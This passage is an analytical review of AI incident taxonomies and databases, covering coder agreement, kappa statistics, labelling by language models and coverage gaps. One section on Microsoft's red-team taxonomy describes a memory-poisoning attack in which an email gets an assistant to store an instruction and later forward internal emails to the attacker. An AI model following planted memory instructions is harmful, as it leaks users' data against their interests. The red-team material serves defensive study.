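A coverage test by Pitre and colleagues partly addresses this worry. Three annotators described the errors in 200 debates before they saw the taxonomy, and the team could match 93.4% of those errors to one of the taxonomy's specific categories. When the annotators then used the taxonomy, the overlap between their sets of labels was 0.73 for specific categories and 0.82 for the broad headings. Those scores aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with MAST's 0.88.

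The team also coded 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Agents stuck with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates but 8% of successful ones. The coder didn't know how each debate had ended, which makes the comparison fairer. Part of the gap follows almost by definition, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer can hardly have recovered from its mistakes.

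### Starting from attacks instead

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems before others do, used a different method for *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025). It started with failures it had found while testing Microsoft's agents, had specialists across the company review and extend the list, and interviewed agent developers outside Microsoft. It sorted the failures by whether they threaten security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents or already existed in other AI systems.

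The categories look very different from MAST's. They include agent impersonation, memory poisoning (planting false or malicious content in what an agent remembers) and ways around human approval. Ordinary runs on benchmark tasks would rarely contain any of these, because nobody is attacking the agents. Another category is the loss of knowledge in an organisation that hands too much of its work to agents, which could take years and would not show up in the trace of a single task. Needless step repetition is the most common failure in MAST's data, but red-teamers have little reason to record it unless an attacker could exploit it.

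The same event can also get different names under the two methods. In Microsoft's main example, an attacker sends an email that gets an assistant to store an instruction in its memory. Later, the assistant follows the instruction and forwards internal emails to the attacker. The attack worked in 40% of attempts, and in more than 80% after the team told the assistant to check its memory before replying to emails. Microsoft classifies the attack as memory poisoning. A MAST coder who had only the trace of the later run would see an agent sending emails its user never asked for, and would probably label it task derailment.

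## Whether different coders choose the same category

One team can file an email attack under memory poisoning while another team, using a different taxonomy, files the same attack under task derailment. Coders who share a taxonomy also disagree, so a difference between two groups' counts may come from the coders rather than the incidents.

### How kappa corrects for chance

The raw percentage of agreement flatters coders, because people who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

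κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance if each coder used every category as often as they actually did but assigned the codes at random.

In this invented example, two coders decide whether a human or an AI system caused each of 50 risks:

| | Coder B: Human | Coder B: AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: Human | 20 | 5 | 25 |
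| Coder A: AI | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 35 of the 50 risks, or 70%. Coder A chooses Human for 50% of the risks and Coder B for 60%, so by chance they would both choose Human for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and both choose AI for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

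Papers often describe kappas with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these cut-offs, and equally skilled coders can get different labels depending on the number of categories. Suppose two coders each pick the right category 85% of the time and make their mistakes at random. With two equally common categories their kappa would be 0.49, and with ten it would be 0.69, mainly because chance agreement falls from 50% to 10%.

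Some categories have an order, such as severity scores or the EU AI Act's risk levels. Choosing 2 when another coder chooses 3 is a smaller disagreement than choosing 5. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account by weighting each disagreement by the square of its distance:

κ*w* = 1 − (Σ *wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ*) / (Σ *wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ*), where *wᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)²

*Oᵢⱼ* is the share of records that Coder A put at level *i* and Coder B at level *j*, *Eᵢⱼ* is the share expected by chance, and *k* is the number of levels. On a five-level scale, a one-step disagreement has a weight of 1/16 and a four-step disagreement has a weight of 1.

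The weights can change which set of ratings shows more agreement. Suppose two coders rate ten incidents and each uses all five levels twice. If they differ by one step on four incidents, their weighted kappa is 0.90 and their ordinary kappa is 0.50. If they differ on only two incidents, but one coder chooses 1 and the other chooses 5 each time, their weighted kappa is 0.20 and their ordinary kappa is 0.75.

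Cohen's kappa compares two coders. For three or more, researchers can use Fleiss's kappa, which has the same form. Its *pₒ* is the share of coder pairs that agree, averaged over the records, and its *pₑ* is calculated from how often the coders as a group used each category. They can also calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair and average the results. These versions assume that each coder picks one category per record, which is a problem when a record fits two, as AI-generated disinformation does in the MIT repository's domains. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss's kappa to coders who can each choose more than one category.

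### When almost every record is post-deployment

Kappa can also be very low when coders nearly always agree. Suppose the same two coders now decide whether 50 incidents arose before or after deployment:

| | Coder B: Post-deployment | Coder B: Pre-deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: Post-deployment | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| Coder A: Pre-deployment | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 47 | 3 | 50 |

Raw agreement is 88%, well above the 70% in the earlier example. But each coder chooses post-deployment 94% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%. Kappa is (0.880 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about −0.06, which means the coders agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

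The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses eye examinations used to decide whether animals should breed. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, also 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 agreements were "yes". In the paper's rebalanced version, with 27 "yes" agreements, 26 "no" agreements and the same seven disagreements, kappa was 0.77.

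Some statisticians see this as a defect of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares kappa with measures such as AC1, which stay close to raw agreement even when all the agreement is in one category. Such a measure would give the timing coders a score near 88%, but between them they labelled six incidents pre-deployment and didn't agree on any. Their codes would therefore still be unreliable for a researcher studying failures that arise during development. The sample also has too few pre-deployment incidents to show whether the coders could recognise a clear case. Testing that would take many more such cases and a separate agreement score for each category.

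Uneven categories probably inflate raw agreement on the causal codes for real incidents. The MIT tracker classifies only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, so a random sample of 50 would contain about one. Two coders could reach very high raw agreement on timing just by choosing post-deployment every time. This is an inference from the tracker's overall shares, not a result MIT has reported, and it applies less to entity and intent, where incidents are more evenly divided.

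Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *RiskNet*. They grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents and classified them with the MIT taxonomies and the EU risk levels. They compared several models with expert labels on part of the data. The model they chose for the full dataset got timing right 94% of the time, but its F1 score was 0.34. F1 combines the share of a category's records that a model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. If this F1 is an equal average over three timing values (pre-deployment, post-deployment and other), a model that always answered "post-deployment" would get about 0.32. The timing labels in the full dataset are therefore probably almost useless for finding pre-deployment incidents, even if 94% of them are right.

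A larger model that Zhang and colleagues tested was slightly less accurate on timing (93%) but had a much higher F1 score (0.58). Anyone who compared the two models only on accuracy would choose the one less suited to studying the rarer values.

### Two experts and ten incidents

The MIT tracker's labels are useful only if its language model classifies incidents reasonably. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot that compared eight models with two experts on ten incidents from AIID. The team picked one incident from each of its seven domains and a second from each of the three most common: discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety.

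The two reviewers had backgrounds in AI research. They read the raw reports separately, followed the same instructions as the models, and had to ignore anything they already knew about an incident. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels. Each incident required ten severity ratings, three causal codes, and one code each for domain, subdomain and EU risk level.

Before discussion, the reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. The severity kappa is low for two experts reading the same documents. This may be partly because most incidents involve only a few of the ten harm types, so most ratings are at the bottom of the scale. Two reviewers can easily agree that a deepfake scam did no environmental damage, but such agreements raise kappa little when most ratings are that low.

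The team then compared each model with the consensus labels. It used weighted kappa for severity and EU risk level, and the percentage of exact matches for the other taxonomies. With the original instructions, the models did as follows:

- **Harm severity:** several models exceeded the experts' agreement with each other. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 did so most clearly.
- **Causal codes:** all eight models comfortably exceeded the experts' agreement.
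- **Domain:** most models were close to the experts' agreement, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it.
- **Subdomain:** the models that fell short did so by about one incident.
- **EU risk level:** four of the eight (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had negative kappas, so they matched the consensus less often than chance would predict.

The eighth model was Sonnet 4, which the tracker was already using. Only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 matched or beat it on nearly every taxonomy.

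The MIT team attributes the poor EU results partly to the models' difficulty in telling the definitions apart. The levels are also awkward to apply to incidents because the Act mostly assigns them by a system's purpose. A hiring tool can be high-risk even if its mistake was minor, while an ordinary chatbot can have a lower level even if its advice contributed to a death. A coder who looks at the damage instead of the purpose could easily choose the wrong level. RiskNet's models also did poorly, choosing the right level only 50% to 54% of the time.

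To improve the results, the MIT team asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their EU ratings, especially ratings that differed from the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every taxonomy.

That result came from the same ten incidents the team had used to find the mistakes. Clarifications written to fix errors on particular incidents will usually help on those incidents, whether or not they help on others. The team also tried several models and six revised sets of instructions and picked the best combination, so the best result was probably partly due to luck. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the revised instructions, which should deal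 with both problems.

Ten incidents are also too few to measure agreement precisely. If two coders agree on seven of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 35% to 93%. The MIT team therefore treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and gives more weight to patterns that hold across taxonomies.

### A low bar for the model

The comparison with experts also favours the models because MIT compared the experts' labels with each other before the experts discussed them, but compared the models' labels with those the experts agreed on afterwards. If discussion corrects some of the experts' mistakes, the agreed labels are more accurate than either expert's own.

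For example, suppose two experts and a model each choose the right domain for 80% of incidents, independently of one another, and discussion always leads the experts to the right one. The experts would both be right on only 64% of incidents, and would rarely agree on the rest because they would have to make the same mistake. The model would match the experts' consensus on 80% of incidents, which is well above the rate at which the experts initially agreed with each other, even though it was no more accurate than either of them. Comparing the model with each expert's original labels would be fairer.

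MIT's *incident view*, the tracker's page for individual incidents, describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts. It also warns that some misclassifications probably remain and advises users to check any trends with further analysis. The comparison is reasonable given the pilot, but a kappa of 0.31 on severity is a low standard to match. Determining whether harm is becoming more severe requires better agreement from both people and models.

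In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with individual people, which avoids this problem. They wanted to count narrow sets of incidents, such as those involving autonomous vehicles on US roads that caused injury or property damage in a given year. They used the model to check whether each incident had the right subject (here, autonomous vehicles) and the right event (injury or damage), with true, false or indeterminate as the possible answers.

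Three people coded a sample of incidents for the vehicle question and four did so for a question about chatbots and self-harm. They did not see the model's answers. The table gives the average kappa between two people and between a person and the model.

| Question | Decision | Two people | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| | Right event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
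| | Both right | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| | Right event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| | Both right | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on the combined decision more than people agreed with each other. But on vehicles it was much worse than people at recognising the right event, which the combined score doesn't show. This may be partly because the separate decisions have three possible answers while the combined one has only two. The instructions told the model to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. If a person answers "false" about the subject and the model answers "indeterminate", they disagree on that decision but agree that the incident is not a full match.

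Merging answers like this is fine for counting full matches, but the combined score would be misleading evidence that the model can identify who was harmed.

One person's answers matched the model's perfectly on the chatbot question (kappa 1.0). Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels, so they don't rely on that pair. The other three pairs average about 0.75, still above the 0.68 for pairs of people. They call the exercise a sanity check because it used few coders and ran the model only once.

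They also chose the sample to include records the model had judged to be full matches, partial matches and non-matches. This avoids the problem in the timing example, where nearly every record belonged in one category. But the resulting kappas don't show how often people and the model would agree across the whole database, most of which doesn't concern vehicles or chatbots.

### Designs that raise agreement

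Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 for RiskNet's expert labels, based on 2,285 incidents, by far the largest human-coded sample among these studies. A language model produced preliminary labels, two experts reviewed and coded each incident, and a third settled their disagreements.

Both experts started from the same suggestions, which may have inflated their agreement. If an incident could reasonably be 4.3 (fraud) or 3.1 (false information) and the model suggests fraud, both experts may accept that without much thought, when two experts starting from a blank form might have disagreed. If each expert accepts the model's label automatically on half the incidents, independently of the other, they will agree automatically on a quarter of them. Nobody can tell from the 0.74 how large this effect was. Zhang and colleagues could estimate it by having two more experts code a few hundred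 of the incidents without suggestions.

Discussing the categories first also raises agreement, as it did for MAST. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, avoided both problems and reports perfect agreement. The paper sorts failures of AI products into six classes according to which part of the system or its management failed:

- model drift, when the model's behaviour changes without the developers intending it;
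- infrastructure, such as overloaded servers;
- integration, such as outdated documents in a search index;
- evaluation, when the tests themselves miss a problem;
- safety and compliance;
- operations, such as a missing alert.

Bajaj labelled 50 incidents. An engineer from Meta then labelled 20 of them using the six definitions and a description of each incident, without examples, training or discussion of Bajaj's choices. They agreed on all 20, so kappa was 1.00. The agreement expected by chance was 21%.

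This is a better test of written definitions than most of the others, but it isn't strong evidence that the taxonomy is unambiguous. If the true rate of agreement were 86%, two coders would still agree on all 20 incidents about 5% of the time. The sample also covered only five of the six classes, because Bajaj had no real incidents in the operations class.

The descriptions may have made the task easier too. A simple program that looks for keywords in the titles and descriptions matched Bajaj's labels on 49 of the 50 incidents. Bajaj developed the keywords on those same incidents, so this doesn't show that the program would work on new ones, but it suggests that the wording often indicates the class. A coder working from conflicting news stories would find the task much harder. The engineer had also written one of the papers that Bajaj discusses, and may therefore have thought about failures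 in a similar way to Bajaj, who discloses the connection.

The engineer found four of the incidents ambiguous but still chose the same class as Bajaj. In two of them, a model invented legal advice or citations. These could be classed as model drift by their mechanism or as compliance by their consequences, and both coders went by the consequences. If a third coder classified by mechanism, agreement would fall even though everyone understood what had happened.

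### Why coders disagree

A low kappa doesn't show why coders disagreed, and different causes need different remedies.

Vague definitions are the easiest to fix. If coders disagree about whether "deployment" includes a public test version, a sentence in the instructions can settle it. Coding of EU risk levels improved after MIT clarified its instructions, which suggests that unclear wording was part of the problem there, although the team still has to confirm this on new incidents.

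Better definitions can't supply details that a report leaves out. For the unexplained bus crash in Toyooka, one coder might guess at a software fault and another might choose "unclear". Requiring "unclear" in such cases would make them agree, but neither would know any more about the crash. High agreement may therefore show only that coders were equally cautious. To test whether missing details cause disagreement, researchers could give the coders an investigator's findings and see whether they then choose the same category.

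When categories overlap, two coders can disagree and both be right. Lambros and Wilson (2026) found this in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compares incidents with OWASP's list of the main security risks for software built on language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, bases the list on expert opinion. Lambros and Wilson had three models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, separately assign each of 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories or mark it as out of scope.

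A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of those categories because it is misinformation, someone is using AI as a weapon, and it may get past safety filters by using video instead of text. Lambros and Wilson conclude that neither people nor models can reliably separate the three. Rewriting one definition wouldn't help much, because the video has all three properties. Letting coders choose several categories would help, as would a rule about which category takes priority, though that rule would make some categories look rarer than they are.

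They also checked what share of the incidents placed in each category belonged there. The share was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as numbers so that a model can search it by meaning. Many incidents in that category concerned poisoned data or other data-quality problems instead. The share was 31% for exposure of hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so a single incident can involve both.

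These figures rely heavily on one author, who labelled 1,200 incidents from their text alone, then looked at the three models' votes and made a final decision. The initial labels differed from the models' consensus on about 900 incidents (75%), and the final decisions differed on 553. After seeing the votes, the reviewer agreed with the models on roughly 350 more incidents. The models' votes may have reflected details the reviewer had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to three votes against one. A second reviewer would have helped distinguish these explanations, and Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that relying on one reviewer is their main limitation.

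They attribute the high disagreement to ambiguous categories, but with labels from only one reviewer, they can't rule out that the models misread the incidents or that the reviewer had an unusual understanding of the categories. In a smaller check on 46 incidents that a separate OWASP group had collected and labelled, the classification reproduced only 26% of the group's labels. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.20, but that compares the experts' ranking of risks with a ranking from the incident data, so it doesn't measure agreement between coders.

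Finally, coders can agree on the definitions and the facts and still disagree because their values differ. For example, they might disagree about whether YouTube's election-fraud recommendations harmed society. Severity ratings often involve similar judgements, such as whether losing a job is worse than a minor injury. A strict rule could make the coders agree by forcing one of them to record a view they don't hold. Keeping both ratings would be more informative, since a reader may want to know that the coders disagree.

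Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They could clarify the definitions, then add evidence, then let coders choose more than one category, measuring agreement on new incidents after each change. Whatever disagreement remained would be a rough estimate of how much comes from judgement. The MIT pilot tried only the first of these changes, and tested it on incidents the team had already used.

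### A model that repeats itself

Researchers can repeat the coding of an incident more cheaply with models than with people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran each model three times on every incident and measured how often it gave the same answer. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, averaging 69%.

Consistency is useful because a model that changes its answer between runs must sometimes be wrong, if only one answer is correct. But a model can also repeat the same mistake. One that labelled every incident "post-deployment" would be perfectly consistent on timing but would mislabel every failure that arose during development. In the pilot, Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent model overall but among the three that most clearly exceeded the experts' agreement on severity.

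Consistent mistakes can be harder to correct than random ones. If a model's answers vary on whether an incident was intentional, running it several times and taking the most common answer may help. Repeated runs won't help if the model always attributes a biased hiring decision to the AI because journalists write "the algorithm rejected her". Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. The OWASP reviewer rejected the consensus of three models on 46% of incidents, which suggests that models may often make the same mistakes, although that figure also depends on the reviewer.

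### What the scores refer to

The scores below come from different tasks, samples and measures, so readers can't use them to rank the taxonomies by reliability. The highest scores come from small samples. The only score from a large sample, 0.74, comes from experts who worked from a model's suggestions.

| Scheme | Record | Coders | Sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker: harm severity | Incident reports | Two experts, working separately | 100 ratings of 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
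| MIT tracker: EU risk level | Incident reports | Two experts, working separately | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Monitoring question: vehicle injuries and damage | Incident summaries | Three people and one model | Mix of matches and non-matches | Kappa 0.56 between people, 0.69 with the model |
| Monitoring question: chatbots and self-harm | Incident summaries | Four people and one model | Mix of matches and non-matches | Kappa 0.68 between people, 0.81 with the model |
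| RiskNet: MIT taxonomies and EU risk level | Groups of news reports | Two experts, after a model's suggestions | 2,285 incidents | Kappa 0.74 |
| OWASP: 20 security categories | Security advisories and news summaries | Three models, checked by one author | 1,200 of 6,639 incidents | Author's initial label differed from the models' consensus on 75% |
| *Evaluation Blindness*: six failure classes | Incident descriptions | The author and one engineer | 20 incidents | Kappa 1.00 |
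| MAST: 14 failure modes | Agent traces | Three annotators who had refined the definitions | 10 traces | Kappa 0.88 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Published risk statements | One author per risk | None | None |

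## What the catalogues cover and what they miss

A catalogue could lack most of the failures its users want to know about even if coders agreed on every record in it. A database might hold nearly every AI failure that made the national news in the United States last year, but almost none of those in rural clinics or companies' internal logs. Its coverage could be nearly complete or close to zero, depending on which failures it is supposed to include.

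### Frameworks against the pooled categories

Slattery and colleagues counted how many of the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains each source framework mentions. In the April 2025 version, which draws on 65 documents, the average is 8. The broadest document, a 2024 paper by Gabriel and colleagues, mentions 19, or 79% (the repository paper gives 70%). A company that based its risk assessment on a typical framework would overlook about two-thirds of the kinds of risk that other authors had already described.

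The first five subdomains in this table appear in the fewest documents. The last two are there for comparison.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| 1.3 Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 1% |
| 6.4 Races between developers or states | 21% | 1% |
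| 1.2 Toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| 1.1 Unfair treatment or portrayal of groups | 63% | 6% |

Risks that more documents mention don't always have more entries in the database. Nearly twice as many documents mention unfair treatment as mention toxic content, but toxic content has more entries. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of the database even though only about three documents mention them.

A risk can be important even if its percentage is low. Authors may rarely mention a risk because it is unlikely, because it is new, or because specialists discuss it elsewhere. The multi-agent subdomain, for instance, was a late addition to the repository. The low figure for worse performance may be partly due to the rule that each risk gets only one code. If a document describes a biased system that also makes more errors for some groups, the coder may file the risk under unfair treatment instead.

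The repository's inclusion rules also affect these figures, because they exclude taxonomies of a single kind of risk and documents that aren't in English. A detailed classification of the ways people might mistreat sentient AI systems wouldn't qualify, so the 3% for AI welfare doesn't measure how much researchers have written about the subject. A government's list of AI risks published only in Chinese or Portuguese would also be missing.

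The 24 subdomains come from the documents themselves, so this comparison can't reveal a risk that every author overlooked. Incidents provide an outside check. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to code incidents with the same subdomains and found 22 of the 24 among 1,901 incidents, so most of the categories describe something that has already happened. But the models had to assign each incident to one of the 24 subdomains, so they couldn't identify a missing category either.

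### What people warn about and what goes wrong

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers warn about with harms in the 869 incidents that AIID held in January 2025. The developers' warnings come from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card describes a model's uses and limitations. The researchers' warnings come from a version of the MIT repository with 967 risks.

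Most developers had written nothing useful about risk in their model cards. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections still contained the default template. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the risks from the 9,668 cards with real content, which gave 37,401 mentions. GPT-4o then sorted the mentions and the incidents into the MIT repository's seven domains. It classified each item three times, and the team kept the categories it chose at least two of the three times.

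Developers mostly warned about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions) and about systems that fail or perform badly (37%). Those domains account for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers' main concerns are relevant to about half of recorded harm. They wrote much less about four other domains:

| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
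| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The risks developers describe differ most from recorded incidents in the area of misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. One model card includes the warning that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". Someone could use that ability to make a deepfake scam, but the warning doesn't mention scams or any other use of the faces.

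Rao and colleagues also describe misinformation as a risk that both groups underestimate, and write that misuse and misinformation together make up the largest share of incidents. But their figures put that share at 35%, compared with 51% for the two domains that developers emphasise, so although developers neglect misuse, they do focus on the domains where most incidents occur.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms feature far more in research than in AIID, where their share is 4%. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' focus forward-looking, since such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. They may be right, but the comparison can't show it, because a 4% share could mean either that these harms are rare or that they are common but journalists seldom report them as AI incidents.

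The developers' figures include copies, because developers who adapt a popular model often keep its card. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections, so one team's paragraph about bias may count thousands of times. Rao and colleagues kept the copies because the other two sources also contain repeats, but this means the 44% measures how often a warning appears on the website, not how many developers thought of it.

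The labelling of risks is another weakness. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks, and with 83% of the MIT team's labels when Rao and colleagues tested it on the repository. For 32 risks in that test, GPT-4o chose the malicious actors domain and the MIT team chose another. Rao and colleagues point out that many of these could reasonably belong in either domain. One of them, which the MIT team had filed under AI system safety, was about anonymous people accumulating resources online.

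This matters because the published comparison uses the MIT team's labels for researchers' warnings but GPT-4o's labels for incidents. The 32 risks are about 3% of the repository, so misuse's share of researchers' warnings might have been closer to 20% than 17% if GPT-4o had labelled those too, unless it also moved some risks out of that domain. An increase of that size would remove more than half of the gap between researchers and incidents. The gap for developers is much too large to explain this way, and GPT-4o labelled both sides of that comparison.

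### How an incident gets into a database

AIID is itself selective. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, calls its counts a known minimum because incidents enter AIID only through media coverage or voluntary submission.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The scope filter keeps accidents out of ATLAS, which covers only attacks by an adversary. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% of all incidents would enter the database.

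Some incidents are more likely to pass the filters than others. If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer, the user can post a screenshot, and the company may have to respond publicly. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

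AIID also depends on a small group of people. When Mengesha and colleagues studied it, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of them told the researchers that they submit stories they happen to come across, though some also search for incidents or translate foreign reports. A change in what a few of them read could therefore change the mix of incidents, even if AI systems stayed the same.

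Language matters even for scams that follow the same template everywhere. A deepfake of a local doctor or politician works because people in the area trust that person, and local news outlets may be the only ones to report it. The AI Incident Database (2026) gives this as one reason it needs reports in other languages. It also acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its new entries because they are prominent in the news.

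RiskNet gives an idea of how much more a wider search can find. Zhang and colleagues included a huge multilingual archive, 8.8 million Chinese-language articles, and nearly three million more from a commercial Chinese news service. The resulting collection is many times the size of AIID, which had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked. Part of the difference comes from how each project defines an incident and groups reports, so it doesn't measure how many incidents AIID has missed.

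A larger news collection won't necessarily help with slow or diffuse harms. An article counts as an incident in RiskNet only if it identifies who was involved, what kind of event occurred, which AI system was responsible, and when or where it happened. Zhang and colleagues need these details to match articles about the same event. An article about radiologists gradually losing skill because they rely on AI would probably fail this test, because it describes no single event.

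An incident can also be in a database without being easy to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in two databases. The OECD's monitor has a filter for affected workers, which returned 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" and found 126, of which 57 were about labour. The gap between 600 and 57 doesn't measure how much AIID missed, because more than a third of the OECD's 600 were future threats, while Ledford left speculative harm out of the AIID set. The keyword search would also have missed any AIID incident that used none of the search words.

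### Failures that stay inside companies

News-based databases can't record a failure that only the system's developer knows about. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect detailed records of incidents involving their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse these records if the companies keep them private. This is a particular problem for agents because the trace that would explain a failure is usually on the company's servers.

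Companies seldom volunteer the information, even when the law requires them to disclose risks. Firms registered with the US securities regulator must disclose risks that could matter to investors, so Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

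The gaps in the filings reflect what investors care about. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of incidents where a system failed, made errors or was attacked, but in only 2% of incidents that damaged things such as public information or democratic processes. A company can lose money if its own system is hacked, but if changes to its search engine cut readers off from independent newspapers, most of the harm falls on other people.

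All 1,901 incidents were already public, so the study can't show how many others the companies kept to themselves. New reporting laws may not make such incidents public. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no duty to combine or publish those reports. California's law for developers of the most advanced models covers only very serious events and doesn't require public disclosure.

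### Separating harm from exposure

A rising incident count can mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that journalists pay more attention. The OECD adjusts for attention by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate use directly. Their method starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and what period is covered. For each of two periods, an analyst then estimates the number of opportunities for harm (*exposure*) and the number of times harm happened (*harm*). Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and comparing the two rates shows whether each use has become more dangerous.

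Their main example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm means that the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source counts these conversations, so the team combined several:

1. From figures on ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly US chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
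2. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this percentage to all chatbots in every month.
3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the team estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
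| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues write the last calculation as 3/1.7, which is upside down, but their answer of 0.55 is about right. They classify the trend as "Mitigating" because exposure rose while the rate of harm fell. The other categories are "Escalating" (both rise), "Concentrating" (exposure falls but the rate rises), "Receding" (both fall) and "Unclassifiable" (the direction of either change is too uncertain to determine). Allowing roughly for uncertainty in each estimate, they put the chance of Mitigating at 59%, Unclassifiable at 32% and Escalating at 10%.

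The example shows why absolute harm and the rate of harm need separate figures. Chatbots gave an estimated 1.6 million more bad responses in 2025 than in 2024, even though each conversation was less likely to contain one. Someone planning crisis services would care more about the increase, while someone testing a developer's safeguards would care more about the rate.

But the fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the percentage of undesirable responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives an average of those percentages. If other chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the true rate fell less than calculated. This may well be the case for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. OpenAI also ran the tests on difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too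 high for ordinary ones, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million may also be too high.

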